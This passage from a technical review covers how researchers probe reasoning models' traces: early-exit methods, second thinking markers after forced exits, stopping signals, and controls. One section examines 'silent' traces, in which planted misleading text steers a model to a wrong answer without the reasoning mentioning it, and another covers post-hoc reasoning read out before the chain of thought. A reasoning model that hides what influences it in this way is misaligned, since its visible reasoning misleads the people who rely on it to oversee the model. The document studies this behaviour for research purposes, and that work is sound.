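| R1-Distill-1.5B, Dynasor | 2.5% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B, DEER | 1.3% | 32% | 26% |
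| Qwen3-14B, Dynasor | 2.8% | 64% | 40% |
| R1-Distill-14B, DEER | 16.3% | 22% | 4% |
| R1-Distill-14B, Dynasor | 28.4% | 45% | 14% |
| QwQ-32B, DEER | 33.9% | 44% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B, Dynasor | 22.8% | 57% | 25% |

Size alone can't explain these differences, because the two 14-billion-parameter models have very different rates. The rates include problems on which the model closed the block itself before the rule fired, and none of those replies contained a second marker. Among problems where the rule cut the trace short, the rate was 43% for R1-Distill-14B with Dynasor and 46% for QwQ-32B with DEER.

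Much of the reasoning cut from the trace reappeared in the reply. With DEER, QwQ-32B's average reply grew from 636 to 2,282 tokens, so a 44% saving on the trace became 9% overall. Koh and colleagues gave these replies a separate token limit, which let them run longer than the original methods allow. The growth may be somewhat smaller in normal use.

The text before the second marker resembles the reasoning that the cut removed. In R1-Distill-14B's DEER traces on MATH-500, second markers were rare when the cut removed less than a fifth of the reasoning, but appeared in about 40% of replies when it removed more than nine tenths. Across 168 replies with a second marker, the length of the text before it correlated at 0.67 with the number of reasoning tokens saved. Words such as "Wait" appeared almost only before the second marker. The correlation pools all five benchmarks, so part of it may arise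 because harder problems need more reasoning both before and after a cut.

The amount of missing reasoning doesn't fully explain the second markers. An empty thinking block leaves out all the reasoning, yet R1-Distill-14B never wrote a second marker after one. For this model, the problem seems to come from interrupting reasoning that has already started. QwQ-32B, however, wrote a second marker in 60% of replies after an empty block, which Koh and colleagues attribute to a habit it learned in training.

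### Directing more attention to the marker

Koh and colleagues suspected that the model pays too little attention to an inserted marker. When a language model processes a token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, which controls how much that token contributes. The weights add up to 1. The researchers added a constant $\alpha$ to the marker's score before the softmax, in every layer, for all tokens of the reply. This changes a weight $w$ to

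$$w' = \frac{e^{\alpha} w}{e^{\alpha} w + 1 - w}$$

Setting $\alpha = 4$, the value used for R1-Distill-14B, raises a weight of 1% to 36%, so this is a strong intervention. With DEER, it reduced this model's rate of second markers from 16.3% to 3.8% and nearly halved the length of its replies. Average accuracy rose slightly, from 73.3% to 75.1%. The effect depended on the marker itself, since boosting the token just before it made second markers more common.

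The test shows that extra attention can make the model switch to answering, but not that a lack of attention caused the failure. Other changes also worked. Inserting the marker twice lowered the rate to 4.4%, and adding a sentence before the marker in which the model announces its final answer lowered it to 0.1%. Forbidding a second marker alone made replies longer and reduced accuracy to 69.4%.

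Extra attention also lowered accuracy on the traces where the first marker had failed, from 92% to 80% on 99 MATH-500 problems and from 84% to 68% on 44 GSM8K problems. Some of the continued reasoning was therefore useful, probably because the early-exit rule had cut the trace too soon.

### What this means for the two kinds of probe

A probe that reads only the next token can't detect continued reasoning. If the cue ends with an open box, the next token will nearly always be part of an answer, even if the model would have kept reasoning without the cue. When Koh and colleagues added an open box after the inserted marker, the rate of second markers fell to 1.6% and the average reply fell to 136 tokens. But a short reply doesn't show that the model was in its usual state for answering. It may have given a candidate answer that it would have rejected after a few more sentences of reasoning.

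Letting the model write freely creates a different problem, because the early answer may depend on reasoning done after the cut. Suppose the prefix ends with "So three and a half days is 84 hours." If the model then writes "Wait, 84 times 60 is 5,040", closes the block again and answers 5,040, the probe records 5,040 as the prefix's answer even though the model worked it out later, and so places the settling point too early.

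A researcher can look for second markers, but this will miss some replies in which the model keeps reasoning. Of Qwen3-14B's replies after a DEER exit, 70 contained "Wait", and only 27 of those had a second marker. Reply length is another useful check. Qwen3-14B wrote an average of 2,903 tokens after an empty thinking block, compared with 822 after full reasoning, so a no-reasoning baseline measured with an empty block would include a great deal of reasoning.

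### Correct answers in the wrong format

Closing the block early can also change the form of the answer. In *ThinkLess*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) inserted the marker at different points in the traces of a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy first fell as they moved the marker later, then recovered towards the end of the trace. They report that many of the apparent errors were correct answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. On a GPQA multiple-choice question, for instance, a model answered "18" instead of the letter A. In another case it wrote a full sentence where the task required a single word.

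Their method, also called ThinkLess, closes the thinking block immediately and adds a short instruction about the format of the answer. The results for the 7B model show how much the instruction helped:

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Empty block | Empty block and format instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.2% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
| MMLU | 60.9% | 54.0% | 57.1% |
| BBH | 69.3% | 62.0% | 65.3% |
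| GPQA | 30.8% | 31.3% | 40.9% |

On MMLU and BBH, the instruction recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Formatting therefore matters, but the results don't support Li and colleagues' claim that the loss is only a surface effect. The GPQA result is hard to interpret because some traces probably hit the token limit before the model could answer. Full reasoning averaged more than 5,500 tokens, and the limit was about 8,000.

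Li and colleagues also argue that the closing marker holds a compressed version of the reasoning. In their attention maps, the deeper layers focused increasingly on the markers at the boundaries of the trace. When they inserted a marker every 16 tokens, the model's internal states at these markers had cosine similarities of about 0.9. But the same token in the same role would tend to produce similar states even if the answer had changed. A correct answer after an empty thinking block also doesn't show that the model reasoned silently, because the 7B model's replies averaged 394 tokens, which is long enough to include written reasoning.

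This approach works less well on harder problems. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) reports that ThinkLess lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy from 95.3% to 56.4% on MATH-500 and from 77.1% to 3.3% on AIME 2024.

### Reading the token after the marker

A probe can avoid both long replies and answer formats by reading the model's next-token probabilities. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) adds the closing marker $E$ to the question $Q$ and prefix $R_i$, then computes the entropy $H_i$ of the next-token distribution. The basic form needs no worded cue. The entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the first token of its reply, which is only indirectly related to its uncertainty about the answer. If every possible reply starts with "The", the entropy is zero even when the model is evenly split between 84 and 5,040. If the model is certain of 5,040 but equally likely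 to begin with "The" or "So", the entropy is 0.69.

Wang and colleagues therefore stop when the entropy becomes steady, not when it reaches a particular level. They take a reading after every paragraph and update a running mean $M$ and variance $V$:

$$M_i = (1-\alpha)M_{i-1} + \alpha H_i, \qquad V_i = (1-\alpha)V_{i-1} + \alpha(H_i - M_i)^2$$

Here $\alpha$ is a weight of about 0.2, unrelated to the attention constant above. Reasoning ends when the variance, corrected for its starting value, falls below a threshold. Suppose the mean is 0.5, the variance is 0.04, and all later readings are 0.5. The variance then falls by a fifth with each paragraph and drops below 0.001 after 17 paragraphs. The rule therefore ends reasoning whether the model is steadily certain or steadily undecided.

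On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the method used 12% to 22% fewer tokens for the same accuracy than giving every question the same token limit. However, Wang and colleagues measured these savings with "Final answer:" added after the marker. Two newer models gave informative readings without these words, but older distilled models needed them. Wang and colleagues also added the words when they sampled answers to measure accuracy, because the model might otherwise continue thinking after the marker, a behaviour that Koh and colleagues later studied.

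For GPQA-Diamond, the main results include only questions that the model eventually answered correctly in more than 80% of sampled replies. When all questions were included, the method had no advantage over a fixed limit. On questions the model couldn't solve, the entropy often never stabilized, and the reasoning ran to the limit.

### Reading how close the model is to stopping

ThinkBrake takes its reading before anyone adds a marker. At the end of each sentence, it compares the probability of the closing marker with that of the most likely other token, $y^*$:

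$$m_i = \ln \frac{p(y^* \mid Q + R_i)}{p(E \mid Q + R_i)}$$

ThinkBrake inserts the marker if this margin is at most a threshold $\tau$. Song and colleagues chose $\tau = 0.1$ for the Qwen3 models, so the marker must be at least 90% as likely as the best alternative. If "Wait" has probability 0.42 and the marker 0.40, the margin is 0.05 and the reasoning ends. If the marker has only 0.30, the margin is 0.34 and the model continues. With greedy decoding, the rule is equivalent to adding a small fixed bonus to the marker's score at sentence ends.

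The margin therefore measures how close the model is to ending its reasoning by itself. It contains no information about which answer the model would give or whether different answers are competing.

#### Why the best cut in hindsight saves so much

Song and colleagues first estimated how much an ideal stopping rule could achieve. They inserted the marker after every sentence, let Qwen3-4B-Thinking answer each time, and selected the best cut afterwards. Across mathematics and tool use, this oracle raised accuracy by 8 percentage points and used 72% fewer reasoning tokens. On the four mathematics benchmarks, the average results were approximately:

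| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 86% | 0% |
| Best cut in hindsight | 94% | 54% |
| ThinkBrake | 80% | 27% |

The oracle uses the correct answer to choose a cut, so it can skip every wrong early answer and stop where the model happened to be right. It therefore benefits from lucky guesses, like the first-correct rule for settling points, whereas a practical rule has to choose one cut without access to the correct answer. The oracle also counts only tokens inside the thinking block, so any reasoning the model does after an inserted marker can help the oracle but isn't counted.

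ThinkBrake lowered accuracy by 9.9 points on AIME 2024 and 13.4 points on AIME 2025. Song and colleagues argue that it didn't stop too early, because it used more tokens on average than the oracle. But that average could hide early stops on some problems if the rule stopped too late on others. Song and colleagues instead attribute the losses to faulty reasoning after the model has already found the answer. That doesn't explain why the full traces, which contain even more reasoning, were more accurate.

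The losses were smaller for other models. Across all six mathematics and science benchmarks, ThinkBrake cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning tokens by 8.2% with no loss of average accuracy. For a 7B distilled model, it cut reasoning tokens by 30% and lowered average accuracy by 1.7 points.

### Being able to answer and being about to stop

An early answer and the stopping margin depend on different probabilities. If $C$ is the cue and $a$ an answer, they are

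$$P(a \mid Q + R_i + E + C) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(E \mid Q + R_i)$$

The probabilities of answers after the cue show what the model would answer if someone ended its reasoning. The probability of the closing marker is a separate measurement of how likely the model is to end its reasoning at that point. After the sentence about 84 hours, a model might give 5,040 a probability of 0.9 when given the cue, but give the closing marker a probability near zero without it.

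An informal, single-author write-up from 2026 reports a large gap between these two quantities in Qwen3-1.7B. On GSM8K problems, the early answer became correct and stayed correct from a median of about 30% of the way through the trace, though the write-up's summary gives this point as about halfway for most of the problems the model solved. The probability of the closing marker stayed very low long after that point and jumped only when the model wrote out its final answer.

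One control paired each question with a trace from a different problem. Cued accuracy collapsed, which suggests that the correct answers depended on the model's own reasoning. But an unrelated trace can also mislead the model or make it answer the wrong problem, so this control doesn't replace a no-reasoning baseline.

The author then took the sentence stating the final answer from the end of each trace and inserted it in the middle, usually after the early answer had stopped changing. The table shows how often the closing marker became the most likely next token.

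| Inserted text | Closing marker most likely |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer, after settling | 94% |
| The same sentence with another number | 8% |
| The model's own answer, before settling | 16% |
| The answer to a different problem | 19% |
| Text that gives no answer | 0% |

The author concludes that the model stops when it has stated an answer that matches the one it computed internally. The results fit this explanation, but the model could also be comparing the stated answer with its earlier text. By the time the early answer has settled, many traces may already contain the correct number. Repeating the test only on traces where the number hasn't yet appeared would distinguish between the two explanations.

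The author traced the decision to stop mainly to a few layers near the end of the network and named them the termination circuit. One of the model's 28 layers supplied about 40% of the marker's score. With the four most important components disabled, the model still reasoned coherently but could not stop. Copying the full internal state from a real stopping point to an earlier sentence end transferred the decision in about 99% of cases, while the best single direction in that state reproduced only about 20% of the effect. The author reports similar results for Qwen3-8B and Magistral-Small-24B on MATH-500, but all of this is one person's informal work.

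Koh and colleagues found a related pattern in R1-Distill-14B. On MATH-500, 78% of its complete traces had a boxed answer immediately before the closing marker. None of the DEER traces that led to a second marker had a boxed answer before the inserted marker, but 93% had one immediately before the second. These models seem to write an answer before closing the block, whereas an early exit closes the block before the answer is written.

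If the stopping signal stays low until the model states its answer, a rule such as ThinkBrake can remove repeated checks afterward but little of the reasoning before it. An early-answer curve may reach its final level much sooner, so it can't predict where the model would stop by itself.

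## Where the early answer comes from: question, trace or planted text

A curve of early answers can rise because the reasoning in the prefix brings the model closer to a solution. It can also rise because a longer prefix contains more words related to the topic, or because the text has just stated an answer that the model can copy. If the curve is high at the start, the answer may come from the prompt, which may include background documents or a misleading hint along with the question. Researchers can separate these sources by changing one and keeping the others fixed.

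### Replacing the trace with text of the same length

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, did this for the trace. They tested five models (Qwen3 4B, 8B and 14B, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b) on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond and all 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro. They cut each trace at 10% intervals, measured in tokens, from 0% to 100%, then closed the thinking block and read the probabilities of the next token. For the Qwen3 models, they added a sentence about limited time before the closing marker, but leaving it out gave similar results.

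With an empty prefix, the models answered 31% to 42% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly. With the full trace, they got 49% to 73% right. To find out what produced this gain, Ballon and colleagues replaced the prefix with three other texts of exactly the same length:

- Random tokens from the model's vocabulary, which keep only the length.
- The beginning of a trace about a different question, which keeps the form of reasoning but has the wrong content.
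- The model's own trace with its tokens in random order, which keeps the words but destroys the argument.

Earlier experiments swapped traces between problems or randomised part of a prefix, but Ballon and colleagues compared all three replacements at the same truncation points. The table shows how many percentage points each text added to MMLU-Pro accuracy at the full length of the trace.

| Model | Accuracy, empty prefix | Own trace | Random tokens | Another question's trace | Own trace, shuffled |
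|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 40.4% | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1% | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.4% | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5% | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.4% | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

Length alone explains almost none of the gain, and reasoning about another question made the models worse. The shuffled traces kept 23% to 33% of the gain, so roughly two thirds to three quarters of it depended on word order. On GPQA-Diamond, the shuffled traces kept 1% to 39% of the gain, but that benchmark is too small for precise estimates.

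These figures measure accuracy, which doesn't always track the probability of the correct answer. If a shuffled trace raises the probability of the correct option from 0.20 to 0.35 while a wrong option stays at 0.40, the text has moved the model towards the correct answer, but accuracy doesn't change. The true effect of the words alone could therefore be larger or smaller than the table suggests.

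#### Reasoning or a stated conclusion?

The replacements show that the content of the trace matters, but not which part. As in the 2023 tests, the model may be copying an answer stated near the end, and none of the three replacements tests for this. Shuffling breaks up the sentence that states the answer along with everything else, but it keeps the number of times each option letter occurs, which might explain some of the remaining gain. The swapped text often has no conclusion, because Ballon and colleagues took the opening part of a trace at least as long as the original.

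Two of their results make copying plausible. Accuracy rose most steeply between 60% and 100% of the trace, and in gpt-oss-120b the last tenth changed the early answer on 30% of the GPQA-Diamond questions. Some of these late changes may come more from matching an answer to its letter than from solving the problem. One question is which of four exoplanets, labelled a to d, has the highest density, but options A to D list the planets in a different order. gpt-oss-20b identified planet c as the densest well before the end of its trace, but matched it to option D only in the closing sentences. A probe that read the letter before then could have recorded a wrong answer even though the model had already solved the problem.

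A more direct test would delete every sentence that names an answer and leave the rest of the trace intact. If accuracy stayed high, the model would be using the reasoning itself.

The readout can also interfere with the measurement, as Qwen3-8B shows. The model's accuracy dropped over the last 10% of the trace, when the finished reasoning should have helped most. In 27% of cases it used a LaTeX box, although the prompt asked for a single letter. On MMLU-Pro, its early answers were correct for 34% of the traces with a box and 72% of those without. After a box, it chose option A 68% of the time. At the full trace, about a quarter of its probability went to tokens that weren't option letters. The 18.1-point gain in the table therefore probably understates how much its reasoning helped.

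#### When another model takes over

Ballon and colleagues also gave one model's prefixes to a second, usually stronger model. They used cuts at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the trace, and kept only prefixes after which the first model's early answer was wrong. The second model either answered immediately or continued the reasoning before it answered. These are the results when gpt-oss-120b took over from gpt-oss-20b:

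| Benchmark and condition | Correct answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, immediate answer | 19.3% | 55.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond, after continuing | 55.4% | 27.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, immediate answer | 17.7% | 50.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, after continuing | 61.1% | 23.9% |

When it had to answer immediately, the larger model repeated the smaller one's mistake more than half the time. It seems to have picked up the mistake from the prefix, although two related models may also make the same mistakes independently. The larger model did much better when it continued the reasoning, and Ballon and colleagues conclude that the incorrect traces contain information a stronger model can use.

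But gpt-oss-20b corrected many of its wrong early answers by the end of its own trace. On MMLU-Pro, its early answers were wrong in about 50% of the readings at these four cuts, and in only 25% after the complete trace. So at least 49% of the wrong early answers must have become correct without help from another model. Handing the trace to gpt-oss-120b therefore added at most about 12 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, and by the same calculation at most about 16 on GPQA-Diamond. Nobody can say how much gpt-oss-120b used the smaller model's reasoning without knowing how often it solves these questions with no prefix.

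The success rates fell as the prefixes got longer. On MMLU-Pro, the second models corrected 46% to 69% of the wrong answers when they continued from the 20% cut, depending on the pair, and 21% to 45% when they continued from the 80% cut. Longer prefixes may make the second model more likely to keep the first model's mistake. But the questions also differ between the cuts, because those the first model still gets wrong at 80% of its trace are likely to be harder than those it gets wrong at 20%.

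### What the prompt already supplies

The no-reasoning baseline is much closer to the final result in forecasting than on science questions. For *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, researchers at Goodfire and Eternis tested a 32-billion-parameter model that Eternis had trained to predict news events, such as which court would hold a particular hearing. They gave the model an empty thinking block and the opening tag of an answer, then compared its answers with those it gave after full reasoning, running each version ten times per question.

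The answer from the empty block matched the most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the 302 test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. The model also had to state a probability that its answer was correct. Ranking the test questions by this probability gave almost the same order with and without reasoning (rank correlation 0.90).

Most of the test prompts contained news articles, usually five, so the model often had more than the question to work from when it answered "without reasoning". In an 8-billion-parameter version of the model, accuracy was between 86% and 94% when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and between 26% and 33% when they didn't. For many questions, the early answer probably came from the articles.

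#### Why agreement doesn't make the reasoning useless

Agreement with the answer from an empty block doesn't show how much the reasoning helped. Suppose the two answers match on 67 of 100 questions. Reasoning could then have changed accuracy by anything from -33 points, if it replaced a correct answer on each of the other 33 questions, to +33, if it corrected a mistake on each. Measuring the effect requires comparing accuracy with and without reasoning. In the forecasting experiment, reasoning added 1.9 points on the test questions. In Ballon and colleagues' experiment, it added between 18 and 33 points.

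The gain in forecasting may be small because, when the immediate answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among the model's candidates. Reasoning can't easily supply a name that is in neither the articles nor the model's memory. It corrected only 4% of these wrong answers and kept the same wrong answer in 72% of cases. This result is more informative about forecasting from limited evidence than about reasoning in general.

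The 67% also needs to be compared with how often repeated runs with full reasoning give the same answer. In the 8-billion-parameter model, on average, only 66% of runs on a question gave the most common answer, even at the lowest sampling temperature. If the larger model varies as much, an answer from an empty block may match the usual answer about as often as a single run with full reasoning does. That would strengthen the evidence that the answer is available before the reasoning, and it would mean that some of the 33% that don't match are due to random variation rather than the reasoning.

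Reasoning may also help without changing the leading answer, since it raised the leading candidate's probability on about two thirds of the questions. For example, three candidates might start with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and end with 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. The same candidate leads both times, but a model that samples its answer will give it 70% of the time instead of 40%. This improves accuracy if the leading candidate is correct and reduces it otherwise.

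But a sharper distribution after one trace doesn't have to mean that the model has become more reliable. The probability of an answer $a$ over all the traces $r$ that the model might write is

$$P(a) = \sum_r P(r)\,P(a \mid r)$$

Suppose the model is evenly split between two candidate answers before it reasons. Half of its traces end with a probability of 0.95 on the first answer, and the other half end with 0.95 on the second. The leading probability rises from 0.50 to 0.95 in every trace because each trace commits the model to an answer, but across many traces the model is still evenly split. To tell whether reasoning has made one answer more likely overall, a researcher has to measure the distribution after several independent traces on the same question.

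The reading from the empty block helps predict which questions the model will get right. The researchers divided the test questions into thirds by how widely the model's immediate answers were spread. After full reasoning, the model was right on 56% of the third with the least spread, 39% of the middle third and 13% of the third with the most. They then trained a classifier on signals of this kind to decide when the model could skip its reasoning, which saved 30% to 47% of tokens and changed accuracy by no more than about one point. In their figures, reasoning raised accuracy by about four points in both the middle third and the third with the most spread, although they write that it helps mainly in the middle third.

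#### Reading an answer before the first word of reasoning

Researchers can also look for an answer at the same point with an activation probe, which doesn't force the model to give one. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes on activations at the last token before small instruction-tuned models began to reason. On most tasks, the probes ranked a question that the model would answer "yes" above one it would answer "no" more than 90% of the time. The full version of the paper, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, gives 69% to 88% for logical deduction, the task on which reasoning generally improved accuracy most. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction often reversed the answer. But Cox and colleagues shifted them at every later token, including the answer itself, so the result doesn't show whether the change worked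 through the model's state before reasoning.

### Planted text that the trace never mentions

Text in the prompt can influence the answer without appearing in the reasoning, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues found with their planted hints. In the forecasting experiments, the researchers removed one article at a time from the 8-billion-parameter model's prompt. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than 0.05, and in 107 of these the reasoning changed no more than it does between ordinary runs. Some of the 107 cases may be noise, because the researchers averaged only three runs per prompt. If the stated probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the averages for two identical prompts will differ by more than 0.05 about 54% of the time.

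Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, used planted text that had a much stronger effect. They added one false sentence after the options of a multiple-choice medical question. The sentence either made up a clinical claim to support a particular wrong option, such as a claim about how part of the liver drains, or just named that option, as in "The correct answer is D." A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 chose the wrong option 12% of the time with no planted text, 63% with the made-up claim and 73% with the option just named.

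To see where in the trace this influence appeared, they did the following:

1. They took a trace that ended on the planted option but never mentioned the planted sentence.
2. They cut the trace after every fourth sentence.
3. They attached each prefix to the same question without the planted sentence.
4. They let the model continue 30 times from each prefix and counted how often it chose the planted option.

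The planted sentence is removed from the prompt, so it can influence the model only through the prefix. If it had stayed, the model could have taken the answer from it at any cut. The model continues freely from each cut, so the curve shows where the reasoning was likely to lead, not what the model would have said at that point.

The planted option reached a probability of 0.5 at a median of 35% of the way through the trace with misleading evidence, and 72% with only a suggested answer. Its average probability over the whole trace was also higher with misleading evidence (median 0.56) than with a suggested answer (0.24). Linzmayer and Elhadad suggest that misleading evidence shapes the reasoning early, while a suggested answer affects it closer to the conclusion.

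The average and the first crossing of one half show the same order, but the average is safer. A noisy curve can cross one half by chance at one of many cuts, and Wang and Zhu's threshold has the same weakness.

#### How they selected the traces

The curves come from only 40 traces, 20 for each kind of planted text. Each trace had to end on the planted option, not mention the planted text, and come from a question where that text raised the rate of the planted option by more than 20 percentage points. In the set of questions they came from, this model took the planted option in 1,779 traces, and only 208 of those did not mention the planted text. The timing might be different in the 88% that did.

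GPT-4.1 labelled which traces were silent. In a check on 100 texts, a human annotator agreed with all 35 of its "silent" labels, so these labels seem reliable. But the definition of silent differed between the two kinds of planted text. For misleading evidence, a trace was silent if it didn't state or paraphrase the false claim, even if it drew further conclusions from it. For a bare suggestion, a trace was silent if it didn't refer to the suggestion, even if it argued for the same option. A silent trace could therefore reason from false evidence from its first sentences, whereas a suggested letter contains no claim to reason from. This may explain part of the difference between 35% and 72%.

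#### The missing clean traces

All of these curves had to rise, because Linzmayer and Elhadad chose traces that ended on the planted option. A trace that reached the same wrong option without planted text would also lead the model there once the prefix was long enough, so only the timing of the rise can be evidence of the planted text's effect. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that without a matched set of clean traces, they can't distinguish the late rise after a bare suggestion from the usual late commitment to an answer.

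Without the planted sentence, the model still chose the target option in 12% of runs, and those traces could have served as a comparison. If they also reached one half about 72% of the way through, the suggestion would have left little sign in the reasoning. If they reached it at 90%, the suggestion would have made the model commit earlier.

A late rise also doesn't mean the suggestion had no earlier effect on the model. The original prompt contained the suggested answer, so a cued answer might have named it from the first token. The transplanted prefix can show only influence that had entered the text.

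A second set of 40 traces gives some evidence for this more direct influence. These traces were also silent, but they ended on an option other than the planted one. Linzmayer and Elhadad attached prefixes of these traces to the prompt with the planted sentence still in place. The probability of the planted option fell to one half at a median of 29% of the way through the trace for misleading evidence and 55% for a bare suggestion. After the complete trace, the median probability was 3% for misleading evidence and 28% for a bare suggestion. So the model still often gave the suggested answer even after a full line of reasoning for another option.

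### Controls for crediting a rise to the reasoning

For planted text, the missing comparison can be written as a sum of two effects. Let $p(u, r)$ be the probability of an answer with prompt $u$ and prefix $r$. The prompt $u_1$ contains the planted sentence and $u_0$ doesn't. The model wrote $r_1$ after seeing the sentence, and $r_0$ is an equally long prefix that it wrote without seeing it. Then

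$$p(u_1, r_1) - p(u_0, r_0) = \underbrace{[p(u_1, r_1) - p(u_0, r_1)]}_{\text{directly from the prompt}} + \underbrace{[p(u_0, r_1) - p(u_0, r_0)]}_{\text{through the trace}}$$

Suppose the planted answer has a probability of 0.90 with the original prompt and prefix, 0.40 with the same prefix after the clean question, and 0.10 with a clean question and a clean prefix. The total difference is 0.80, of which 0.50 comes directly from the prompt and 0.30 comes through the trace. Linzmayer and Elhadad measured the second probability at every cut, but they had a clean value only for the empty prefix. This calculation requires clean traces that are a fair sample of what the model writes without the planted sentence, whatever answer they reach. Comparing when the model commits to an answer instead requires clean traces that end on the same option.

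An ordinary curve with no planted text needs a different set of comparisons:

| Possible source of the early answer | Comparison |
|---|---|
| The question or documents in the prompt | The same prompt and cue with an empty prefix |
| The length of the prefix | Random tokens of the same length |
| The general form of reasoning | An equally long prefix from another question |
| Individual words or option letters | The same prefix with its tokens shuffled |
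| A stated answer that the model copies | The same prefix without the sentences that name an answer |
| Chance differences between runs | Several traces and repeated readings for each question |

The comparisons should use the same cue and readout as the original curve. They should also cover every cut, because a replacement that has no effect when the trace is cut at one-tenth of its length may still raise or lower the curve at later cuts.

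A researcher can then credit the reasoning only with the part of the rise that the replacements don't reproduce. For gpt-oss-120b on MMLU-Pro, shuffled words produced 10.8 of the 33.1 points, so the other 22.3 depend on word order. Some of those points could still come from copying an answer stated in the trace, because Ballon and colleagues did not test traces with the stated answers removed.

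## Whether the curves show correct or faster reasoning

A rise in confidence that comes from the reasoning can still lead to a wrong answer. If confidence curves differed between right and wrong traces, a researcher could use them to find mistakes without an answer key. Two studies found hardly any difference between the average curves, while three others found a usable signal. Much of this disagreement is because the studies' curves don't all measure confidence in the same answer.

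### One wrong trace, two curves

Suppose a model makes a mistake on the question about the minutes in three and a half days: "A day has 24 hours. So three and a half days is 82 hours. 82 times 60 is 4,920. Let me check: 80 times 60 is 4,800 and 2 times 60 is 120, which makes 4,920 again." The correct answer is 5,040. With invented probabilities, the trace gives these two curves:

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
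|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 5,040 (correct) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Probability of 4,920 (the model's answer) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The curve for the correct answer drops sharply at the mistake, but plotting it requires the answer key. The curve for the model's own answer can be plotted without the key, but it rises at every step, as it would in a good solution.

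In a trace that reaches the correct answer, the curve for the correct answer and the curve for the model's own answer are identical. Comparing right and wrong traces by their correct-answer curves will show a difference almost regardless of what happens earlier in the trace, because these curves end high for right traces and low for wrong ones. If the comparison uses the model's own answer instead, the curves end high for both groups, because a finished trace has usually stated its answer. Any sign of a mistake then has to come from the earlier part of the curve or from small differences at the end.

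### Confidence that rises in right and wrong traces alike

In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions about pictures. At each token of the reasoning, they opened the answer field and measured the probability of the model's own eventual answer, right or wrong. They then subtracted the probability of that answer with no reasoning. The average curves for right and wrong traces rose almost together.

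The subtraction limits this result to changes in confidence. If confidence goes from 0.5 to 0.9 in right traces and from 0.3 to 0.7 in wrong ones, both rise by 0.4 and the plotted curves coincide, although confidence is 0.2 higher throughout in the right traces. The level of confidence would then distinguish right traces from wrong ones, even though the size of the rise would not.

Welch and colleagues tested the level separately by measuring how well confidence in the finished answer ranks right answers above wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table shows MathVista results for the same model without and then with a prompt to reason, and for a sister model trained to reason.

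| | No reasoning | Prompted reasoning | Reasoning-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 63.6% | 70.4% | 80.3% |
| Ranking by answer probability | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Ranking by agreement among ten samples | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |

Reasoning improved the answers but made their probabilities less informative, to varying degrees. On MMMU-Pro-Vision, a set of exam questions presented as images, the reasoning-trained model's ranking score was 0.357, compared with 0.450 for the model that didn't reason. But agreement among separately sampled traces became more informative, which fits the earlier point that repeated answers are better evidence when they don't share the same text.

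An equal rise in confidence can't by itself explain the worse ranking, because the answers would stay in the same order if each gained 0.4. Reasoning must therefore raise confidence by different amounts in different traces, or push so many answers close to 1 that little difference remains. Welch and colleagues think that once the text has reached a conclusion, the answer's probability mostly measures whether the answer agrees with the text rather than whether the picture supports it.

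They tested this by masking every mention of the model's answer in its reasoning and measuring the answer's probability again. On 3,900 questions from OK-VQA, which asks about everyday images, this raised the ranking score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. So on these questions, the stated answer caused most of the drop in score that came with reasoning. On MathVista, masking the answer raised the score only from 0.115 to 0.200, far below the 0.522 without reasoning. This is close to the test that Ballon and colleagues' experiment lacked, but it measures how well confidence ranks answers, not how many answers stay correct.

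Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, found a similar pattern in much longer traces. They cut DeepSeek-R1's and Qwen3-8B's solutions to American competition problems at several points and added a cue, written in the model's voice, that it had thought long enough. They then sampled eight replies at each cut and computed the entropy of the answers. The entropy fell very similarly across models and difficulty levels, and it ended low whether the final answer was right or wrong.

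Feng and colleagues therefore dropped answer entropy from their search for features that predict correctness. The best predictor they found was the share of reasoning steps that belong to abandoned attempts. They measured this from the text rather than from probabilities, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label the abandoned attempts. When they sampled 64 traces per problem and picked the one with the smallest share, accuracy on AIME 2025 improved by up to 10%.

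Eight replies measure confidence only coarsely. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.95, all eight replies will agree 66% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be zero. At a probability of 0.999, it would nearly always be zero, so differences between confident traces could easily go unnoticed.

#### What an average can hide

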